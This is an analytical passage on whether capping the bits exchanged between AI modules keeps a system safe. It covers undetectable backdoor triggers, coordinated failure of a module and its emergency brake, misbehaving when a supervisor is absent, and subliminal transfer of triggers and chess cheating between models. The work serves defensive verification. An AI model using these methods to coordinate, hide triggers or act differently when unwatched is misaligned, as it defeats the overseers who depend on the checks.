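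Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to split tasks anyway. He hopes the group could still learn to use outside knowledge, such as the work of a human translator, while weighing the risks of relying on it. The approach depends on whether a limited overseer that can answer only the billion most common queries is universal. Enough copies of a universal overseer could become arbitrarily capable, except at tasks that need knowledge they lack. He argues that if people are universal, some set of simple questions must be sufficient, because all the questions a person could ask in a lifetime would be sufficient. But a sufficient set might be far too large to check.

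Christiano bases his safe and unsafe numbers on intuition, and he offers no experiment showing that a set of 10⁸ queries is enough for difficult work. The objection therefore remains unanswered, and it applies to modular designs generally. A verifier can check a receiver thoroughly if the messages it receives are short enough, but the designer still has to find a way to divide the task that works with such short messages.

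## What a few bits can still do

How many bits a harmful message needs depends on its purpose and on what the receiver already holds. For example, twenty bits are too few to carry a 128-bit key but can be more than enough to cause a crash.

### Secrets, plans and signals

Sending a secret that the receiver lacks, such as a random key, takes about as many bits as the secret contains, so a cap on bits protects long secrets well.

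A message can also select a plan that the receiver already stores. Suppose the warehouse cart's receiver, B, has learned 16 hidden ways of driving, one of which is to ram the shelves. The sender, A, can select any of them with 4 bits, however elaborate they are. A network with a million 16-bit weights can store up to 16 million bits of such plans. It learns them during training, which a run-time bit budget doesn't cover.

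A message can also tell the receiver when to act. If B holds one hidden plan, A can start it with a single bit, and can wait until the aisle is crowded to send it. Even a budget of 20 bits per shift would let A send one such signal at any second. A designer who adopts Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion therefore needs separate limits for secrets, plans and signals, and the limits for plans and signals may have to be zero bits.

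### Recognizing an expected message

Even a long message needs few bits if the receiver only has to recognize it. Suppose B holds a copy of one customer's file, a million bits long, and should act only when A's input is that same file. A can send ten bits instead of the whole file. A and B use shared random data to pick the same ten random sets of positions in the file. For each set, A sends one bit indicating whether the number of 1s at those positions is odd or even. B computes the corresponding ten bits from its own copy.

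If the files are identical, all ten bits match. If the files differ anywhere, each bit still matches with probability 1/2, so all ten match with probability 1/1,024, regardless of how long the files are.

Without shared random data, A also has to tell B which test it used. A can treat the file as the coefficients of a polynomial and send 64 bits, 32 for a randomly chosen point and 32 for the polynomial's value there. Two different polynomials of this size agree at so few points that B would mistake one million-bit file for another less than once in 100,000 times.

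Ahlswede and Dueck proved the general result, known as identification via channels, in 1989. If a receiver must read any message, n uses of a channel with capacity C can distinguish about 2ⁿᶜ messages. If the receiver only has to decide whether the message is the one it expects, the number rises to about 2 to the power of 2ⁿᶜ, provided the sender uses randomized encoding and a small error rate is acceptable. The number of bits required therefore grows with the logarithm of the message's length. For a million-bit file, that logarithm is about 20.

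The receiver gets much less information this way, only a yes or no about one file. A verifier who tries all 1,024 ten-bit messages will also still trigger B's response, because in any given situation one of them matches B's file.

### A password in front of a large power

A system that observes N more bits about its surroundings can sometimes steer them by more than N more bits. To define steering precisely, let G be a randomly chosen goal and O the extra information. The system chooses an action, and the outcome Y depends on both the action and O. The amount of steering is the largest mutual information I(G;Y) that any way of choosing actions can achieve. It measures how much someone who sees only the outcome can learn about the goal.

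A simple case fits the conjecture. Let O be a fair coin flip and the action a single bit. The outcome is 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. A system that cannot see O gets a random outcome whatever it does, so it steers by zero bits. A system that sees O can produce either outcome, so the one observed bit adds one bit of steering.

A password provides a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only if the action includes the correct 50-bit password. Otherwise the outcome is always 0. A system that has to guess the password succeeds once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so it can steer by about a billionth of a bit on average. A system that observes the password can steer by a million bits. Under the conjecture, observing the password should add at most 50 bits, but it multiplies the original amount by about 2⁵⁰, or 1.1 quadrillion.

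This fits the min-capacity theorem, under which a k-bit message can multiply a receiver's expected gain by up to 2ᵏ. The factor is only approximate when steering is measured as mutual information, because in the coin example a single bit raises steering from zero to one. But in both results, small amounts of information can multiply influence.

One reply is that the password works only because the lock and the million-bit channel already existed and the system could already use them. Somebody who steals the password to a rich player's account in an online game gains a great deal from a few dozen bits, but only because the game exists and the player has spent years collecting things. A full count of the information involved would also include everything the thief knows about the game.

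The reply is correct, but it only partly reassures a verifier, because engineers build such locks deliberately. A short code can authorize a payment, open a database or start a machine. Training could also create a lock inside B that nobody designed. The reply is most useful as advice to examine what B could do if switched to its worst behaviour. A mechanical limiter that holds the cart to 1 metre per second instead of 5 cuts the energy of the worst crash by a factor of 25, whatever message arrives.

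### Triggers that no efficient test finds

A backdoor is a mechanism that somebody plants in a module so that a certain input, called a trigger, changes what the module does. The trigger can be a word, a date, a pattern of pixels or a combination of message and scene. Tests reveal the backdoor only if one of them contains the trigger. If the trigger is a specific 50-bit string, trying every possible string at 1,000 runs per second would take about 36,000 years.

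Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding the trigger can be impossible, even with a cleverer method. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few of its least important digits, without the bank noticing.

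Their first method uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The company adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of every application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker sets the decision. Otherwise the original classifier decides.

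If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography relies), no efficient method can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the altered classifier's complete weights. Seeing many triggered applications doesn't help anyone create a new one. However, somebody who examines the weights might notice that the network contains a signature checker.

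Their second method also hides the backdoor from inspection. It applies to a type of network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained. The company follows the prescribed training procedure exactly on the prescribed data, but draws the random weights from a distribution that contains a secret pattern. Adding that pattern to any input flips the decision. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, no efficient method can distinguish this network from an honest one, even with the weights and the training data. This backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the pattern.

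The proof that inspection fails covers only simple networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their result as a proof of concept. Developers usually train every layer of a modern network. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the lattice method depends on cosine functions in the network and lists a more general method as an open problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version for a one-layer network with the more common ReLU units, which relies on a different hardness assumption.

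Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent cannot change. They also propose averaging the network's answers over many slightly noisy copies of the input, a defence that does not require detecting the backdoor. This blocks triggers that change the input by much less than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

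Defenders are better placed against backdoors that enter through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels on examples. Training on those examples produces a model that recognizes triggers, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can train a recognizer the same way. If the rule for triggers is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attacker and defender could learn a rule with a simple secret key, and neither could learn a rule with a cryptographically hard key.

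Kaneko's result is probably also relevant to triggers that arise during joint training without an attacker, because gradient descent must also learn those from data. But the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that set off the trigger. A verifier who examines B before deployment has no such examples, and may not know that a trigger exists.

### When one bit is harmless

A defender of capacity limits has a strong answer to these examples. If A can send only 0 or 1, and B is safe on both values in every situation, then A cannot make B unsafe, no matter what plans B's weights contain or how well A's signal is timed. Checking this takes only two runs per situation.

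A narrow interface also keeps out the signatures that make a trigger impossible to find. In one widely used scheme, a signature is 512 bits long, so it cannot fit in a one-byte message. Any trigger that fits is one of 256 values, and a verifier can try them all. But if B has memory, A could send the signature in 64 one-byte messages. A bit budget well below 512 bits, enforced together with resets, would prevent that.

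The difficulty is in testing "in every situation", because B also reads a camera image, which can easily hold a signature in the last digits of its pixel values. Suppose B crashes the cart if A sends a 1 while the image contains a valid signature. A verifier could test both messages on a billion ordinary images and never see a crash. The resulting statistical guarantee would not cover a pattern with enough error correction to survive the camera's noise that somebody later printed and fixed to a shelf.

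Narrowing the link from A would not help here, because the printed pattern could have triggered the crash without A. The verifier has to restrict what outsiders can put into B's other inputs, or prove that B is safe for all possible values of those inputs. Such a proof is realistic for a small receiver with a few sensor readings, but not currently feasible for a large network that reads images or long documents.

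One bit is also dangerous when B's safety depends on the bit being true, as with a message that the aisle is clear. Also, no check on B alone can establish a property such as "the cart and its emergency brake never fail together".

### Coordination without messages

Modules can act together without communicating. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) study which patterns of joint behaviour the nodes of a network can produce with a given amount of communication. If all the nodes share the same random data and each is free to choose its own action, they can produce any joint pattern without sending any bits, as long as they agree beforehand on how to respond to the data. For example, they can all generate the same random numbers by using a time stamp as the seed for a random number generator.

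Messages become necessary when outside events determine what one node does. If those events set one node's action X, and another node should respond with action Y, the second node has to receive at least I(X;Y) bits per action. Suppose a dispatcher sends one cart to one of ten aisles at random, and a second cart should choose evenly among the other nine. The required rate is log₂(10/9), or about 0.15 bits per assignment, averaged over a long series.

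The same formula applies to harmful coordination. Suppose only A can see whether a supervisor is watching, the supervisor is absent in one case out of 1,000, and B is meant to misbehave in exactly those cases. The formula gives 0.0114 bits per case, or about 11 bits for 1,000 cases. This assumes that A can look at a long series of cases before it sends anything. If A must report each absence as it happens, it needs to be able to send a signal in every case, although it would rarely send one.

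If the modules exchange no messages, B's behaviour must be independent of anything that only A can observe. An interface limit therefore protects against coordination that depends on A's private observations, but not against coordination triggered by an event both modules can observe.

Common randomness can also reduce the communication needed. In the aisle example, suppose the carts' choices must look random to an opponent who studies them for patterns. This takes about 1.85 bits per assignment without common randomness, and 0.15 bits with enough of it. Cuff and colleagues call this stricter goal strong coordination. If only the long-run frequencies have to be right, common randomness doesn't change the rate, because the nodes can follow a fixed list agreed on in advance. For instance, two modules that each count their tasks could both misbehave on the 700th.

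Not every module needs access to the same random data. *Coordination Through Shared Randomness* (Kurri, Prabhakaran and Sarwate, 2019) describes a coordinator that shares one random string with one processor and a different string with another. For each position in the strings, the coordinator broadcasts a 0 if the bits match and a 1 if they differ, so each processor can work out the other's string from its own. Each broadcast bit gives the two processors two bits of common randomness. A verifier who counts only the broadcast would underestimate how much data the modules share.

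### Two rare failures at once

Many safety designs rely on a second module to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose the cart has a separate emergency brake, module C, which watches the aisle and stops the cart if B drives too fast. The cart then crashes only if B and C fail in the same case. Each fails once in 1,000 cases, and no message can pass between them.

If the failures are independent, both modules fail together once in a million cases. But if both compute the same number from the time stamp and fail whenever it is divisible by 1,000, they fail together every time. The table shows the expected number of failures in a million cases.

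| Cause of failures | B fails | C fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chance | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| The same time stamp | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Testing B and C separately gives the same results in both rows, yet the second cart crashes 1,000 times as often. Without evidence of independence, a verifier can conclude only that joint failures are no more frequent than failures of the more reliable module. Adding more backup modules would not improve that bound, because ten modules that each fail once in 1,000 cases could still all fail together once in 1,000 cases.

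The link between B and C already has zero capacity, so lowering the cap could not prevent this. A verifier can instead test the modules together. About 3,000 joint runs would probably reveal failures that coincide once in 1,000 cases, but showing that they coincide in fewer than one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a joint failure. That many runs is feasible in simulation, but testing the modules together is no longer separate verification.

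Joint tests also miss a rule that takes effect only after a certain date. A designer can make such rules harder for the modules to follow by removing data they share. For example, B may not need a clock, and C may not need a count of its tasks. If both need random numbers, each can have its own generator. Resets can erase any counters.

The aisle is harder to remove as a shared input because both modules have to detect it. If they share a laser scanner, the last digits of its readings can serve as a seed just as a time stamp can. Separate scanners with independent noise would prevent this, but the modules could still coordinate using features they both detect, such as the color of a red pallet. A designer can therefore restrict the signals available for coordination but cannot eliminate them.

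### Shared weights and training

To coordinate without messages, modules need a prearranged code, which they can acquire without anybody planning it. The simplest way is to share weights. If B and C are copies of the same network and receive the same input, they produce the same output, including the same rare mistake. A language model that reviews the work of an identical copy may overlook the copy's errors.

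Training one model on another's output can also pass on hidden traits. This is called *subliminal learning* when the output has no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the lists never mentioned animals.

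A trigger can spread in the same way as a harmless fondness for cats. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. For female names that the teacher had not seen in training, the rate was 20.2 per cent. In another experiment, students trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at chess attempted to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

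These are large leaks through training data rather than small ones through a run-time interface. If each of the 90,000 sequences in the French experiment held ten three-digit numbers, the numbers alone could carry about 9 million bits. The student also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens, which carry much more information than the chosen token alone. But once both models have learned the trigger, a single name is enough to activate it in each.

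Narrowing the training data stopped a skill from passing to the student in one case but not in another. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained students on unrelated text that the teacher generated. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities explained 38 per cent of the variation in those outputs, while one trained on only the chosen words explained none. In letter counting, however, a student's accuracy rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on only the chosen words in 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

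Part of the code can be as simple as how often each number appears. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the effect depends mostly on a few rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. The two explanations may apply to different models. In either case, somebody reading the numbers would be unlikely to notice anything.

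The effect depends heavily on how much the teacher and student have in common. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings for pairs of models and counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal exceeded that of every student in a control group. The table gives the share of such students and their median gain in preference.

| Teacher and student | Share above all controls (per cent) | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
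|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19 | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14 | 2.5 |

Other studies of unrelated models disagree about whether any transfer occurs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a million number sequences from a Qwen model led a Llama student to name cats in a few per cent of its answers, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student. Tang and colleagues searched for any training setting that produced an effect, so they could detect transfer that a study of one setting would miss. Together, the results suggest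 that choosing modules from different families greatly reduces transfer by this route but does not eliminate it.

Models that are no longer learning show much weaker hidden associations. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) lists numbers that earlier researchers had linked to animals, such as 087 to owls and 747 to eagles. Telling a model that it loves owls makes it more likely to name 087, and the reverse can also hold. Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, measured how well the two directions agree across 1,110 numbers. The average correlation was 0.11 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.08 in one with 70 billion, and about −0.05 in two small Qwen models.

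These associations would therefore be a poor code for messages between two frozen copies of a model. Training the receiver on the sender's output, or training both on a common teacher's output, is a greater risk because it can give them a shared trigger before either is verified. Both modules could then pass separate tests, and an event that both can detect could activate them together without any bits crossing the interface.
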